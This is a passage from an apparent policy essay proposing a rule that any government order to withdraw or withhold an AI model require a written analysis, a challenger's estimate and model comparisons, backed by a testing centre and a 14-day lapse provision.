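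The escape clause did the most damage, because it let the person facing the challenge decide whether the challenge was needed. George Carver would have held the same power over devil's advocates under the 1975 compromise. An AI rule should remove that choice. Any order to withdraw a public model or hold back a finished one would automatically require the written note, an estimate from a challenger on the cleared list, and a comparison with other models. Such orders should be rare enough for the extra work to be manageable.

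The rule would work best alongside a permanent testing centre, because somebody has to run the tests, keep the list of challengers and score the forecasts. The rule should come first of the three designs, since it needs the fewest new people and applies no matter who holds office. Its weakness is that an official could satisfy it with a perfunctory page. Congress could make that harder by having each restriction lapse after 14 days unless the official has filed the full analysis, and by publishing the forecasts and their scores a year later. An official could still impose a restriction within an hour of a frightening report and file the analysis afterwards.
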